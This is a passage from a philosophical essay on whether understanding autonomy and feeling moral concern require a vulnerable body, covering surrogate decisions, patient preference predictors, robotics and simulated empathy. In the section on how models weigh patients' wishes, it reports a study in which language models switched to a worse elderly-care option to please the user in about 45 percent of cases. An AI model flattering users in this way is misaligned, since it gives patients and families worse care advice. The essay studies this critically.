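Feminist philosophers, disability scholars and care ethicists have long complained that moral philosophy pictures people as independent, rational minds. Roberts (2023) surveys their objections in *Taking Embodiment Seriously in Ethics and Political Philosophy*. The legal theorist Martha Fineman writes of "myths of autonomy and independence" that hide how vulnerable and dependent people are. Others criticise John Rawls, who asked what principles of justice people would choose if they didn't know facts about themselves such as their sex or race. The critics think this leaves out the differences that justice should deal with.

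On relational views of autonomy, people need others' support to govern their own lives, and others can also take that control away. The philosopher Havi Carel, who has a lung disease, describes how distances she used to call near became far or impossible. S. Kay Toombs, who used a wheelchair, reports that strangers would ask her husband what she wanted to drink. Toombs could answer for herself, so the obstacle to her autonomy was the strangers' behaviour, which a theory based only on her ability to reason would leave out.

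Some obstacles are hard to see from outside. Roberts notes that people with type 1 diabetes may have to adjust their insulin for up to 42 factors besides their blood sugar, such as meals, exercise and illness. A doctor might describe a new treatment plan as a minor change without realising how much of the patient's day it would take up.

Roberts separates weak claims about embodiment from strong ones. Almost any moral theory can accept the weak claims, which are that ethicists should pay attention to people's bodies because bodies affect autonomy, harm and fairness. One strong claim is that ethicists should give up general principles and judge each case by its particulars. Roberts rejects this and points out that care ethicists have begun to state their own insights as principles. *Robot Care Ethics Between Autonomy and Vulnerability* (Pirni, Balistreri and colleagues, 2021) does this for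 care robots, proposing that designers use autonomy and vulnerability together as guiding principles.

The weak claims are convincing, but they are about the patient's body, not the body of whoever is judging. Roberts finds out what diabetes does to a person's freedom by enquiring into the lives of people who have it. A doctor without diabetes has to do the same, despite having a living body.

A relational theorist could make the stronger argument that consent matters partly because surgery without it is an assault, and that someone whom nobody could ever touch, hold down or cut might therefore see consent as mere paperwork. This is partly right, since such a being wouldn't know what it is like to be strapped to a table by strangers. But it could learn from people who do know that they hated it, that they felt humiliated as well as hurt, and that some of them still minded years later. Those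 are the facts it would need to understand why consent matters.

### Whether understanding autonomy takes autonomy

The pain premise, that only those who have felt pain can understand it, has a natural counterpart for autonomy. Someone might argue as follows:

1. Only a being that governs itself can understand self-government.
2. Governing oneself requires having values of one's own.
3. A system that feels nothing has no values of its own.
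4. So a system that feels nothing cannot understand autonomy.

Véliz defends the second and third lines, but uses them to support a different conclusion, that algorithms aren't autonomous. The first line is an addition and the weakest part of the argument.

The idea that understanding something requires having it oneself is more plausible for pain than for autonomy, because how pain feels is central to what pain is. Autonomy is mainly a matter of abilities and circumstances that other people can check. A doctor can find out whether a patient knows what the operation is for, and whether anyone has threatened him. Doctors can also recognise that dementia has taken away a patient's capacity without having had dementia themselves. Being autonomous doesn't make anyone good at recognising autonomy, as Charles Baxter's treatment of Dax Cowart showed.

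Having a will of one's own probably does help in understanding that people mind being overruled even when the result is good. Everyone who has had an overbearing parent knows this from experience. A being that had never wanted anything might assume that people care only about results, and could learn otherwise only from what people say.

Véliz herself gives a reason to separate the two questions. She thinks people ask about moral agency either to protect someone, such as a patient who has to make a competent decision, or to determine who should answer for a harm. The first concern is more urgent for patients, while only the second applies to algorithms. So a program that cannot answer for its advice on consent could still give good advice.

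### How well relatives know what a patient would choose

When patients lose capacity, someone else, usually a relative, has to decide for them. In many countries the relative is supposed to use *substituted judgment*, which means choosing what the patient would have chosen. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* separates substituted judgment into a factual question, what the patient would have decided, and a moral claim, that following that decision is right.

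Researchers can't ask unconscious patients what they want, so they test relatives on imaginary cases. In one case, from *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?*, the patient imagines being in a coma after a stroke and unable to breathe without a machine. The patient says which treatments they would want, and the relative separately predicts the answers. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2006) combined 16 such studies, with 2,595 patient-surrogate pairs and 19,526 paired answers. The relatives and other surrogates were right 68 percent of the time. They did no better if the patient had chosen them for the role, or if the two had already discussed the patient's wishes.

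Even 68 percent may overstate how well surrogates know what patients want, because some questions are easy. In a later study of strokes, also called *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, researchers asked 200 patient-surrogate pairs about a clot-dissolving drug, and the surrogates were right 96 percent of the time. But 195 of the 200 patients wanted the drug, so a stranger who always answered yes would have been right 97.5 percent of the time. After the researchers adjusted for chance, agreement was poor in all four of their scenarios.

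Evidence is mixed on whether talking with a patient helps surrogates predict what the patient would want. *I Wish I Knew*, a study of older couples, cites evidence that these talks make surrogates less likely to say they don't know, but don't make their answers much more accurate. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia*, a review of dementia studies, includes one in which surrogates predicted better after hearing the patient discuss their values with a researcher. Perhaps the talks families have on their own are too vague to settle whether someone would want a ventilator.

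These surrogates had living bodies and had often known the patient for decades, yet they misjudged the patient's wishes about a third of the time. Being able to fall ill and die did not tell them what that particular person wanted.

### Predicting a patient's choice by machine

A machine might predict a patient's treatment preferences better than the people deciding on the patient's behalf. In 2014 the bioethicists Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed surveying large numbers of people about treatments and using the results to predict what a patient would want, based on characteristics such as age, sex and religion. Critics objected that such a prediction rests on what similar people want rather than on the patient's own values.

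Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024) responded to them in *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* by suggesting further training of a language model on material from the individual patient, such as emails, health records or interviews. Nobody has yet fully tested such a system, but researchers have evidence about several similar approaches.

Starke, Schopp and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction*, used survey data from 1,811 people in Switzerland to predict whether each would want resuscitation if their heart stopped. Their statistical methods were simpler than a language model. The best accuracy was 70.6 percent, and even the model that used only demographic data predicted people's preferences better than their own partners did.

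Sim, Quek and colleagues (2025), in *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling*, had 15 people in Singapore set up an agent based on GPT-4o to make decisions about resuscitation for them. Across five imagined situations, from a treatable infection to the last weeks of life, the agent and its user agreed on 65 of 75 decisions (86.7 percent). The study explored how people would want to use such an agent and is too small to show how accurate one would be. Some participants wanted it only to help them think, while others would let it speak for them, or even make the decision, provided a human signed off. Six of the 15 could not name anyone they would trust to decide on their behalf, and for them the alternative to an agent might be a stranger.

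In *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025), however, giving language models 20 of a person's choices about who should receive a kidney hardly improved their predictions of that person's other choices. A small program fitted to the same 20 choices got 82 percent right, so the examples contained useful information that the models didn't use. In the study by Cheng and colleagues, GPT-4 did learn from a patient's earlier treatment choices, but examples beyond the first ten added little.

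Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026), in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, are hopeful because of a study in which researchers simulated 1,052 people using two-hour interviews. The simulations matched people's survey answers about 85 percent as well as the people matched their own answers two weeks later. This figure is relative to people's own consistency, so it doesn't show the 85 percent accuracy that Earp and colleagues rightly say would be much better than most human surrogates achieve. If people repeated 80 percent of their answers, for instance, the simulations would have been right 68 percent of the time, the same as the relatives in the 2006 review.

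Machines with no first-hand experience of illness can predict patients' choices about resuscitation roughly as well as families do, though neither is very accurate.

### Why a correct prediction isn't a choice

Several bioethicists object that preference predictors can fail to respect patients' autonomy even when their predictions are accurate. Similarly, a man who fills in his wife's ballot exactly as she would have done still takes away her vote. Diaz Milian (2025) endorses the philosopher Marco Annoni's charge that the predictors fail to respect autonomy because they reduce a decision to what the patient presumably prefers. Daus (2025), in *Personalized patient preference predictors, being-towards-death and human autonomy*, also denies that a more accurate prediction is automatically more respectful. "Being-towards-death" is Martin Heidegger's term for how people live in the knowledge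 that they will die. He thought nobody could face death on another's behalf.

The objection is right about patients who can still choose, since even a perfect predictor would be no substitute for asking them. But Earp and colleagues propose their system only for patients who have lost the capacity to decide. An election can go ahead without one woman's vote, but a hospital has to either ventilate an unconscious patient or not. Whoever decides will be guessing, and a more accurate guess seems to show more respect for what the patient cared about.

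Critics also say that a predictor wouldn't understand the patient's reasons. Earp and colleagues reply that it helps to know that a patient would refuse treatment in a coma with less than a 25 percent chance of full recovery, even if nobody knows why. A predictor could then apply the patient's preferences reliably without much understanding, which may be enough when the patient is unconscious. Reasons matter more in a situation nobody foresaw, because someone then has to work out what the patient's values imply.

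Patients could adopt a prediction as their own choice by approving it in advance. Diaz Milian proposes a living will that a predictor helps to write while the patient can still correct it. Funer and Hempeler (2026) also want more investment in digital tools that help people record their own choices. Prior approval would answer much of the objection about autonomy, though people have been slow to write living wills.

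Earp and colleagues say a predictor should identify the patient's deeper values, not what the patient would actually have chosen. If a woman refused injections only because she was terrified of needles, doctors shouldn't withhold a drip once she is unconscious. That seems sensible in this case. But accuracy studies compare predictions with people's stated choices, so they can't show whether a system has identified anyone's deeper values. The idea that patients don't really want what they say they want is also easy to abuse.

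Not all families accept that the patient's wishes should decide the matter. In *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors*, 21 of 26 experienced surrogates liked the idea of a predictor. The other five wouldn't use one because they based their decisions on what was best for the patient. Hospitals also don't always act on wishes they have heard. *End-of-life decision-making in very old critically ill patients* cites a study in which the care orders in medical records matched patients' stated preferences only 30.2 percent of the time.

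### How much weight models give to the patient's say

Respecting a patient's autonomy requires both knowing what the patient wants and giving it the right weight. In *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026) compared 12 language models with 25 American doctors on 50 dilemmas. Each dilemma offered two medically reasonable options, such as holding a psychiatric patient against their will or letting them go. The researchers labelled each option as promoting, violating or not affecting each of the four principles. They then calculated the weights on the principles that best explained each model's choices, expressed as percentages that add up to 100.

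Autonomy had a weight of 43.7 percent for the doctors as a group, but only 6.1 to 12.8 percent for GPT-5.2, Grok 4, Kimi K2 and Sonar Pro. The other eight models differed from the doctors' overall priorities no more than individual doctors often did. The exact percentages are uncertain because they depend on how the options were labelled. When other doctors relabelled the options, the order of the principles changed for most models, but GPT-5.2, Grok 4 and Sonar Pro were still the furthest from the doctors.

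None of the 12 models has a body, so the lack of one can't explain why four of them gave autonomy so little weight and the others didn't. Unawareness of autonomy doesn't explain it either, because the models usually discussed the principles on both sides in their written answers before choosing. The doctors also disagreed a lot, and in 24 of the 50 cases no more than 70 percent of them chose the same option. Since the four principles have no fixed ranking, an unusual weighting isn't necessarily a misunderstanding, though a patient would want to know about it.

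Basu (2026), in *The Value Sensitivity Gap*, tested how four models changed their advice when a patient stated a preference. The models always acknowledged the preference, but their advice moved by only about half a point to one point on average on a five-point scale of treatment aggressiveness. It moved least when patients said how much they wanted to make their own decisions. That is not worrying in itself, because a patient who wants to decide for herself isn't asking for more or less treatment. The right response is to set out her options, which this scale doesn't measure. Basu also used only two cases, and the models rated their own advice.

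A better test is whether a model treats the patient's wishes differently from other people's. *When Pleasing the User Compromises Care* (2026) used 112 elderly care cases in which the user came to favour a worse option. When the user was the patient, the models had switched to that option by the fifth exchange in 45.3 percent of cases, compared with 14.5 percent when the user expressed no such preference. When the user was the patient's son or daughter, the figures were almost the same, at 44.7 and 15.2 percent.

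This looks more like a wish to please than respect for autonomy. A good adviser would tell the patient that the option is worse and accept that the choice is theirs. If the patient's daughter were seeking advice, the adviser would ask what her father wants. A model could do both without any autonomy of its own, but it would have to keep track of whose body and life the decision is about.

### What Dax Cowart's doctors needed to understand

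A preference predictor would have been no use to Dax Cowart's doctors, because he was telling them what he wanted. They needed to judge whether he had decision-making capacity and, if he did, to accept his answer.

He could clearly express a choice. He changed his mind about the surgery on his hands in return for better pain relief, which is good evidence that he could also reason about a choice. Appreciation is the most doubtful of the four abilities, because he was badly wrong about what life as a blind man would be like. But most people, including many doctors, make that kind of mistake about disability. If the mistake were enough to show that someone lacked capacity, hardly any newly disabled patient could refuse treatment.

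Pain that severe may also have been a controlling influence. If so, the remedy was to treat the pain and ask him again, since overruling him did not relieve it.

The relational view explains, as the list of abilities does not, why Cowart's capacity didn't protect him. He was blind, couldn't walk, and depended on the people he was arguing with. His mother and his attorney could have him moved to another hospital against his will. To be free to refuse, he needed someone who would act on what he said.

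Cowart's later life shows most clearly how autonomy differs from benefit. A prediction in 1973 that he would one day be happier than most people would have been accurate and worth telling him. But a doctor or a machine that took it as permission to treat him by force would still have been wrong about his autonomy. Baxter, who doubted that Cowart really wanted to die, could even believe that the treatment was what his patient truly wanted. A predictor designed to infer a patient's deeper values could make the same mistake, which is a strong reason never to use one to overrule a patient who can still say what they want.

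## Whether moral concern needs a body that can be harmed

Dax Cowart accepted that his doctors cared about him but still thought they had wronged him. A doctor could also fail in the opposite way, by understanding a patient's pain, disability and wishes and applying the four principles correctly without caring what happened to the patient. Some philosophers and roboticists think every artificial system is like this doctor, because nothing bad can happen to it. They hold that people care about one another's troubles because they themselves fall ill, need looking after and die.

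The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. To be moved by someone's trouble, a being has to see that it matters, and not only that it is happening.
2. A being can see this only if things can go badly for it too.
3. Things can go badly only for a being whose body can fail.
4. So only a being with a vulnerable body can have moral concern.

The second line resembles Véliz's claim that understanding pain requires having felt it, but it is about caring rather than understanding. The third line introduces the body, and it needs more defence than it usually gets. If a bodiless being with feelings is possible, it could presumably be lonely or disappointed, so things could go badly for it without any risk of injury.

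### What illness and dependence teach

Phenomenology is the branch of philosophy that describes experience from the inside. S. Kay Toombs, who had multiple sclerosis, used it in *The Meaning of Illness* (1992) to explain why doctors and patients so often misunderstand each other. The doctor thinks about damaged nerves, while the patient thinks about the stairs she can no longer climb. Toombs described five losses that she thought every serious illness involves: the loss of wholeness, certainty, control, freedom to act, and the familiar world.

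Havi Carel, whose lung disease made short distances feel long, also describes "bodily doubt." Healthy people trust their bodies without noticing. Someone who has had to stop for breath halfway across a room no longer assumes that she will reach the other side. She has also learned that healthy people could lose their confidence just as easily.

Toombs and Carel both wrote for healthy readers, so they evidently thought words could convey at least part of this. But understanding it may not make anyone kinder. Carel found empathy badly lacking in the way people treated her when she was ill. Those people all had bodies that could fail, so having such a body was not enough to make them care.

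Alasdair MacIntyre's *Dependent Rational Animals* (1999) centres on human dependence. He complained that when moral philosophers mention sick and disabled people at all, they usually write as if these were always other people. Everyone starts life helpless, many people end it that way, and most are helpless at times in between. A child learns to think for itself only because adults look after it without first working out what they will get in return. Nobody can return exactly the care they received, since the people who later need their help are mostly not the people who cared for them. MacIntyre concluded that human beings need virtues of "acknowledged dependence", such as generosity guided by how badly someone needs help.

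MacIntyre convincingly explains why people need such virtues to live well together. A machine that had never depended on anyone might not need them for its own sake, but its patients would still need it to have them. His account therefore gives us a reason to want concern in a machine that looks after people, but leaves open whether the machine must be dependent to have it.

Other philosophers, including Judith Butler and Eva Kittay, trace moral obligations to the fact that people can be hurt and have to rely on others. Xu, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Situating Vulnerability*, apply this tradition to chatbots. They hold that a system designed to win people's trust owes such obligations to its users, and their argument doesn't require the system itself to be vulnerable. A patient's exposure to harm creates the duty, whoever has to carry it out. A system could owe this duty without caring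 about the patient, just as a hospital can owe its patients a great deal without feeling anything.

Sison and Redín (2021), in *A neo-aristotelian perspective on the need for artificial moral agents (AMAs)*, work in the same Aristotelian tradition as MacIntyre and deny that machines can be moral agents. They distinguish production, which we judge by its results, from action, in which the agent's own goodness is part of the goal. A chess program can choose its moves but can't choose to value something other than winning. If this objection about who sets the goals succeeds, it applies equally to a robot that could be injured, because that robot would also be following an algorithm.

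### An argument from robotics

Morasso (2026), in *Bio-inspired cognitive robotics vs. embodied AI for socially acceptable, civilized robots*, makes the claim about machines directly. Morasso works at the Italian Institute of Technology in Genoa, and the targets are *foundation models*, the large AI models, including language models, that engineers train on huge amounts of data and then adapt to many tasks. The argument has four steps:

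1. Human thinking develops through a body, starting before birth, and each person's experiences shape it, including awareness of their own limits and of death.
2. This is the fundamental reason why people have a natural sensitivity to ethics.
3. Foundation models have no such body or development, even when engineers install them in robots.
4. So they are "ethically agnostic", however much information they absorbed in training, and nobody can credibly align them well enough to make critical social decisions on their own.

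Morasso supports the first step with well-known research, such as Jean Piaget's on the stages of child development and Lev Vygotsky's on how children learn from other people. This research is about how children come to perceive, reason and speak, and it doesn't show where their concern for others comes from.

The argument depends mostly on its second step, which Morasso largely asserts. Morasso calls full embodiment the indispensable condition (*conditio sine qua non*) that explains the human propensity to ethics, and cites two papers there. One is a preprint arguing that AI can't replicate the foundations of human thought. The other is *Mutual human-robot understanding for a robot-enhanced society* (2025), which Morasso wrote with Giulio Sandini and Alessandra Sciutti. It argues that robots and people will understand each other better if their minds develop in similar ways, but it describes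 the ethical issue as "outside the focus of this paper".

Finally, Morasso argues that choosing ethical training data, or adding a set of values afterwards, doesn't guarantee that the system will behave reliably, and illustrates this with Isaac Asimov's stories, in which robots with built-in laws go wrong in situations nobody foresaw. This is a fair reason not to let a machine decide alone, but a good upbringing doesn't guarantee that a person will behave reliably either. "Agnostic" also seems the wrong word for models that weighed the four principles in fairly definite ways when Chandak and colleagues gave them medical dilemmas. The models may do so without caring about anyone, but Morasso doesn't distinguish between having moral priorities and caring.

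Morasso calls the thesis a "working hypothesis" and doesn't claim to have tested it. As an alternative, Morasso would like engineers to build robots that start with few abilities and learn in the company of people, using computer chips that imitate the way nerve cells work. Growing brains from living cells is a more distant possibility. A robot with such chips would not be alive, and nothing in the proposal requires that it could be hurt or die. If it could still develop a sensitivity to ethics, then awareness of death, which Morasso lists among the roots of human ethics, would not be necessary for such sensitivity.

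### Whether a mind needs a body at all

The more general argument that minds need bodies would settle the matter if it worked, since a being without a mind can't care about anyone. McKeown and Lawrence debated this claim in *Does a Mind Need a Body?* (2021).

McKeown argued that minds need bodies. He reasoned that everything that exists is physical, so every mind must exist in something physical. He added that even simple mental abilities, such as noticing one's surroundings and moving through them, need sensors to take in information and something to interpret it. McKeown admitted that this doesn't quite prove his conclusion, because some physical things, such as air, aren't bodies. But he thought people aren't entitled to decide in advance what could count as a body, since the only bodies they know are human and animal.

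Lawrence had the job of arguing the opposite, and found it hard. He argued that a mind needs some physical host but no particular one, just as a chick embryo moved to a different shell might still hatch as a chick. Someone who loses a limb has different experiences afterwards but keeps the same mind. In the rubber-hand illusion, someone strokes a person's hidden hand, and the person feels as if the touch were on a rubber hand in front of them. They may pull away when a needle threatens the rubber hand. Lawrence questioned how fundamental the body can be if such a simple trick can change a person's sense of it.

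McKeown replied that the two of them hardly disagreed, since Lawrence accepted that a mind has to exist in something physical. Lawrence conceded that if whatever hosts a mind counts as a body, the claim that a mind needs a body can't be refuted, but he thought this made "body" too vague to be useful.

We learn little about vulnerability from either side's case. The rubber hand illusion works only because someone is stroking the person's real hand, and people flinch from the needle after a lifetime of avoiding injury. The illusion therefore shows that people can be wrong about where their bodies are, but not that they could feel without a body. A computer in a data centre would meet the requirement in McKeown's argument.

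A companion paper by McKeown, *What do we owe to Novel Synthetic Beings*, uses four grades of embodiment from the philosopher Ron Chrisley. From lowest to highest, a system may exist in some physical material, form a single coherent physical structure, have a body that resembles an organism's, or be a living organism. The claim that everything is physical supports requiring only the lowest grade, so someone who thinks moral concern requires a living body has to argue for the highest.

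McKeown gives a reason to think that bodies matter to values. What a being can do affects what it wants and thinks important. In the film *Her*, an operating system called Samantha loves Theodore and hundreds of other people at once, and can't get him to understand that she doesn't love him any less for it. McKeown warns against assuming that a being has no preferences that matter just because people find them hard to understand. If a bodiless system did care about patients, its concern might look odd to someone who can only sit with one patient at a time.

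### Whether hardship makes people more compassionate

People may well learn concern partly from being hurt, but there might be other ways to acquire it, as with concepts. Every human being can be harmed, so no study of people can show whether concern is possible without vulnerability. Researchers can test whether people who have suffered more also care more, as we would expect if concern came from suffering.

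People who have suffered more do seem, on average, to care more about others. Lim and DeSteno (2016), in *Suffering and Compassion*, asked 224 Americans about their past injuries, bereavements, violence and other troubles. Those who reported more severe troubles tended to describe themselves as more compassionate, with a correlation of 0.36. When offered the chance to donate up to a dollar of their pay to the Red Cross, people who scored high on compassion gave about 25 cents more than those who scored low. A second study found similar results when 51 students had the chance to help a sick stranger with tedious work.

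The review *Epidemiology of compassion* found a positive link between past adversity and compassion in 9 of the 13 tests it covered. Some psychologists call this "altruism born of suffering", a term that *Altruism Born of Suffering and Prosocial Behavior Following Adverse Life Events* introduced. But most of this evidence is correlational, and compassionate people might remember their troubles as more severe. Suffering also doesn't seem to be enough by itself. *Investigating the role of adversity and benevolence beliefs* (2025) reports that, among 1,157 people, those who had been through more bad events in the past year volunteered more only if they already had a high opinion of human kindness.

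However, people who have got through a hardship can feel less compassion for someone who fails to cope with it. Ruttan, McDonnell and Nordgren (2015), in *Having "Been There" Doesn't Mean I Care*, asked 54 participants in a plunge into icy water in Chicago about Pat, a man who had lost his nerve and gone home. Those who answered before their own plunge rated their compassion for him at 4.60 out of 7. Those who answered within a week afterwards rated it at 3.54 and felt more contempt for him.

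To check whether the plunge had just turned out to be easier than people expected, Ruttan and colleagues gave students an exhausting 20-minute memory test and had them judge an employee who had given up halfway through the same test. Students in the middle of the test rated the employee's competence at 54 out of 100, students who had never taken it at 47, and students who had taken it a week earlier at 42. The students in the middle of the test knew as much about it as those who had finished, so knowledge can't explain the difference between their ratings.

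Ruttan and colleagues prefer the explanation that people forget how bad a hardship felt but remember that they got through it, so in hindsight it seems easier than it was. Consistent with this, formerly unemployed people thought unemployment was easier to overcome than other people did, and they had less compassion for a jobless man who turned to selling drugs. Cowart noticed a similar kind of forgetting about his own burns.

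To compare reactions to coping and failing to cope, the researchers then asked 323 people about a bullied teenager. When the boy put up with the bullying, participants who had been bullied themselves felt slightly more compassion for him than the rest did (5.98 against 5.68, a difference that could be due to chance). When he lashed out and injured other students, they felt less compassion than the rest (4.89 against 5.43). Having been bullied made no difference when grief had caused the boy's violence. Few people expect this result; in a final study, 99 of 112 people predicted that a teacher who had overcome bullying would punish the boy less severely than one who had never been bullied.

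So having suffered may make people kinder to those who cope and harsher to those who don't. The differences are about half a point to a point on a seven-point scale. The researchers couldn't randomly assign people to have been bullied or unemployed, but they did assign people at random in the other two experiments. If the effect carries over to medicine, a doctor who finished a gruelling course of chemotherapy might be less sympathetic than a healthy colleague to a patient who wants to stop. That would be a serious failing, because doctors have to respect refusals of treatment.

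### Doctors who became patients

Doctors who fall ill often say that it changed them. *'Walking in the shoes of our patients'*, a review of attempts to simulate illness for health workers, describes a study which concluded that being ill had led family doctors to pay more attention to the whole patient. In *'Reluctant pioneer'*, a study of doctors with long Covid, one doctor said that several of them were ashamed of their earlier lack of empathy, because they used to get irritated when patients weren't pleased with a normal test result.

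The doctors in that example learned that a normal test result doesn't help someone who still feels ill and now has no explanation. This lesson is easy to put into words, and they had probably heard it from patients many times. Falling ill seems mainly to have given them a reason to take seriously something they already knew. This is some of the best evidence that vulnerability matters to concern, although the doctor quoted in the study only hoped that the illness would bring more empathy in the long run.

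Illness can also make a doctor's work harder. *Understanding the User's Point of View*, which compared doctors with cancer to other cancer patients, notes that doctors can find it distressing to treat similar patients later. Being in danger doesn't reliably make doctors warmer. *Empathy and Occupational Health and Well-Being in Ecuadorian Physicians* asked doctors who worked with Covid-19 patients how their relations with patients had changed. Of the 24 who described a change, 16 thought it was for the better and eight for the worse. Six of those eight said they had become more self-centred or more distant, and one of the six had even cut physical examinations short.

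In all these studies, the doctors described themselves. A doctor who has been through something terrible has a motive to believe that some good came of it. Patients would be better judges, and a study could ask them to rate the same doctors before and after the doctors became ill.

### Robots that avoid damage and machines that keep themselves going

If vulnerability helps produce concern, engineers might try to build it into robots. In 2019 the roboticist Minoru Asada proposed giving robots artificial pain. Touch sensors in the robot's skin would distinguish a gentle touch from a damaging blow, and the robot would learn to avoid whatever had damaged it. Asada also proposed something like a mirror system, with circuits that are active both when something happens to the robot and when the robot sees the same thing happen to another. Seeing someone else struck would then trigger the robot's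 own pain response. Asada hypothesized that empathy, and eventually morality, could develop from this sharing of pain.

The weakest step in the argument is from sharing a pain response to helping. A robot that enters its pain state whenever it sees an injury could end that state by looking away. People who faint at the sight of blood share much of the victim's distress but can't help. Asada's robot would need a further reason to help. People born unable to feel pain also sympathise with others, so re-creating one's own pain can't be the only route to sympathy, at least in humans.

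In the same year, Kingson Man and the neuroscientist Antonio Damasio proposed building robots that have to keep their own condition within safe limits. Living things do this with their temperature, energy and fluids, which biologists call *homeostasis*. The robots would be made from soft materials that can tear, and filled with sensors. A bad decision could then damage the body that the robot needs to make and carry out the next one. Such a robot would have a vulnerable body without being alive, which Asada's proposal achieves only in part.

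### Simulated agents that share food

Yoshida and Man (2025), in *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, tested in simulation whether agents of this sort would help each other. The simplest setup imitates an experiment in which capuchin monkeys shared food through a mesh. One agent, the Possessor, has food and can eat it or pass it to the other, the Partner, which has none and cannot act. Each agent's energy is either high or low. At each step, high energy has a 10 percent chance of dropping to low, where it stays until the agent gets food. The run ends if either agent's energy stays low for ten steps in a row.

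The Possessor learns by trial and error to reduce its *drive*, a number that measures how far it is from the condition it needs. Drive is about 0.05 when its energy is high and 3.0 when it is low. Yoshida and Man compared a Possessor that knew nothing about the Partner with three others. One could see the Partner's energy level, which they call cognitive empathy. Another couldn't see it, but half of the Partner's drive was added to its own, which they call affective empathy:

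*total drive = own drive + 0.5 × partner's drive*

The last had both.

When the Possessor's energy is high and the Partner's is low, the link makes sharing the better choice for the Possessor. If the Possessor eats, its own drive stays at 0.05. If it passes the food, it runs a 10 percent risk of dropping to low energy, so its own expected drive is about 0.35. An unlinked Possessor therefore does better by eating. For a linked one, eating leaves the Partner hungry and gives a total of 0.05 + 1.5, or 1.55, while passing the food gives about 0.35 + 0.03, or 0.37.

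The Possessor hardly ever passed food when it had no information about the Partner, and seeing that the Partner was hungry didn't make it share. When the two were linked, both stayed alive for long periods. A linked Possessor that couldn't see the Partner's state passed food constantly, whether or not the Partner needed it. One that was linked and could see the Partner's state passed food more often when the Partner was hungry.

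The results held in two larger worlds. In one, the Possessor had to fetch food and carry it along a row of five squares. In the other, both agents moved around freely, and an agent that ran too low on energy or had an accident couldn't move until the other fed it. Linked agents learned to bring food to a stuck partner.

Real animals can't read each other's energy levels, so Yoshida and Man also gave each agent an outward "expression", a set of five numbers that depended on its internal state. The Possessor learned to work out its own state from its own expression, then used what it had learned to read the Partner's. In the row of squares, linked agents that had learned to do this kept both alive for about 2,100 to 2,800 steps on average, compared with about 350 for agents with only cognitive empathy. Having its own body helped the agent here by giving it something to learn from. But the method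 worked because both agents produced expressions in the same way. A robot built nothing like a patient couldn't learn what a grimace means by studying itself, and would have to learn it from people.

The study shows that knowing about a need is different from being moved by it. It gives less support to the idea that concern comes from vulnerability. The agents in every condition had needs of their own, and those without the link let their partners starve. The sharing came from a term the researchers had added to the equation. They could have added a similar term to a program with no energy level to maintain, which would have had even less reason to keep the food. Yoshida and Man didn't test such a program, so their results can't show that the agents' own needs contributed to the motive for helping.

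The linked agents have a very simple form of moral concern if concern can consist of giving weight to another's need and acting on it, but nothing in the study suggests that they have any if concern has to be a feeling. Even on the first view, the linked Possessor helps the Partner only to lower its own drive. If it could change the 0.5 in its equation, it could get the same relief by setting the number to zero and letting the Partner starve. Most parents would refuse a pill that stopped them worrying about a sick child by making them stop caring. The simulation has no equivalent of that refusal, which seems central to what people mean by concern.

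### What is left for living tissue

Someone who insists on living tissue can accept all of this and still say that nothing in the simulation was hungry, since "energy" was only a number, and that even a robot with a real battery can be recharged after it runs flat. *Why Build a Robot With Artificial Consciousness?* (Smith and Schillaci, 2021) discusses a related worry from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, that a conscious machine without human vulnerability and mortality would be indifferent to human values. People could copy it or switch it off and on again, so it would have little to fear.

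Smith, an artist, replies to Dennett that a machine that didn't expect to die wouldn't have to be at odds with people, and might give more thought to generations far in the future. This is possible, but it only shows that such a machine could be useful to people. It doesn't answer Dennett's question of why the machine would care about them.

Anyone who argues that moral concern requires living tissue still has to say what life adds. If the answer is that death is permanent, engineers could make a machine's destruction permanent too, by building one that nobody could copy or repair. If the answer is that only living things feel, the question becomes what can feel, which Stewart's appeal to the nervous system didn't settle. The remaining answer is metabolism itself, but that can't be enough, because a cabbage has a metabolism and no concern for others. A defender of this answer would have to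 explain what metabolism contributes in animals that do care.

The best evidence that moral concern needs a body that can be harmed is that every being known to care about others is alive and can be hurt. This is a good reason to doubt a machine that says it cares, but it is weaker evidence that a living body is necessary, because until recently there were no non-living candidates to observe.

### Whether anyone should build a machine that can suffer

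The philosopher Thomas Metzinger argues that it would be wrong to create a machine with a conscious sense of itself, because bad or malicious design could make it suffer and anyone could then copy it thousands of times. In 2021 he called for a ban until 2050 on research that aims to produce artificial consciousness or knowingly risks doing so.

Smith answers that the same reasoning would count against having children, who will certainly suffer. He adds that designers might give a machine better ways of handling distress than people have, much as Buddhist training tries to change how people experience pain. The comparison with children is weaker than it looks, because nobody yet knows how to tell whether a machine is in pain. Parents can usually tell when a baby is, and they have some idea of what their child's life will be like.

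Schillaci, the roboticist in the dialogue, points out that it is already hard to tell whether an animal feels pain. Researchers look for nerves that detect damage, pathways from those nerves to the brain, and learned avoidance of whatever caused the damage. An engineer could give Asada's robot a version of all three, and people would still disagree about whether it felt pain. *Nonconscious Cognitive Suffering* (2019) argues that a sufficiently advanced robot might suffer without being conscious. This hardly makes sense if suffering is understood in the usual way, as something that feels bad. But if the paper is right, designers couldn't prevent suffering by making their machines unconscious.

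Metzinger's objection is most awkward for people who think that concern requires the ability to suffer. On their view, a hospital could have an artificial nurse that truly cared about its patients only if someone had built, for the patients' benefit, a machine that could suffer. If concern doesn't require that ability, engineers can try to build machines that give proper weight to a patient's pain without feeling any themselves.

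## Navigation and telling living things from nonliving ones

A robot that could move safely around a ward and tell patients from furniture would be useful to a hospital whether or not it cared about anyone. These abilities don't seem to be the beginnings of ethical judgment, though both involve some grasp of the physical world. If they were, a system with neither ability, such as a language model that only handles text, couldn't apply bioethical principles at all.

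### What finding one's way involves

A hospital delivery cart usually has a map of the building. It estimates how far it has moved by counting its wheel turns, measures its distance from nearby surfaces with a laser scanner, and corrects its estimated position by comparing these distances with the map. It then plans a route, predicts whether its next movement would bring it too close to anything, and slows down or steers away if so. A cart that does this well has information about obstacles, distances and some of the physical effects of its own movement.

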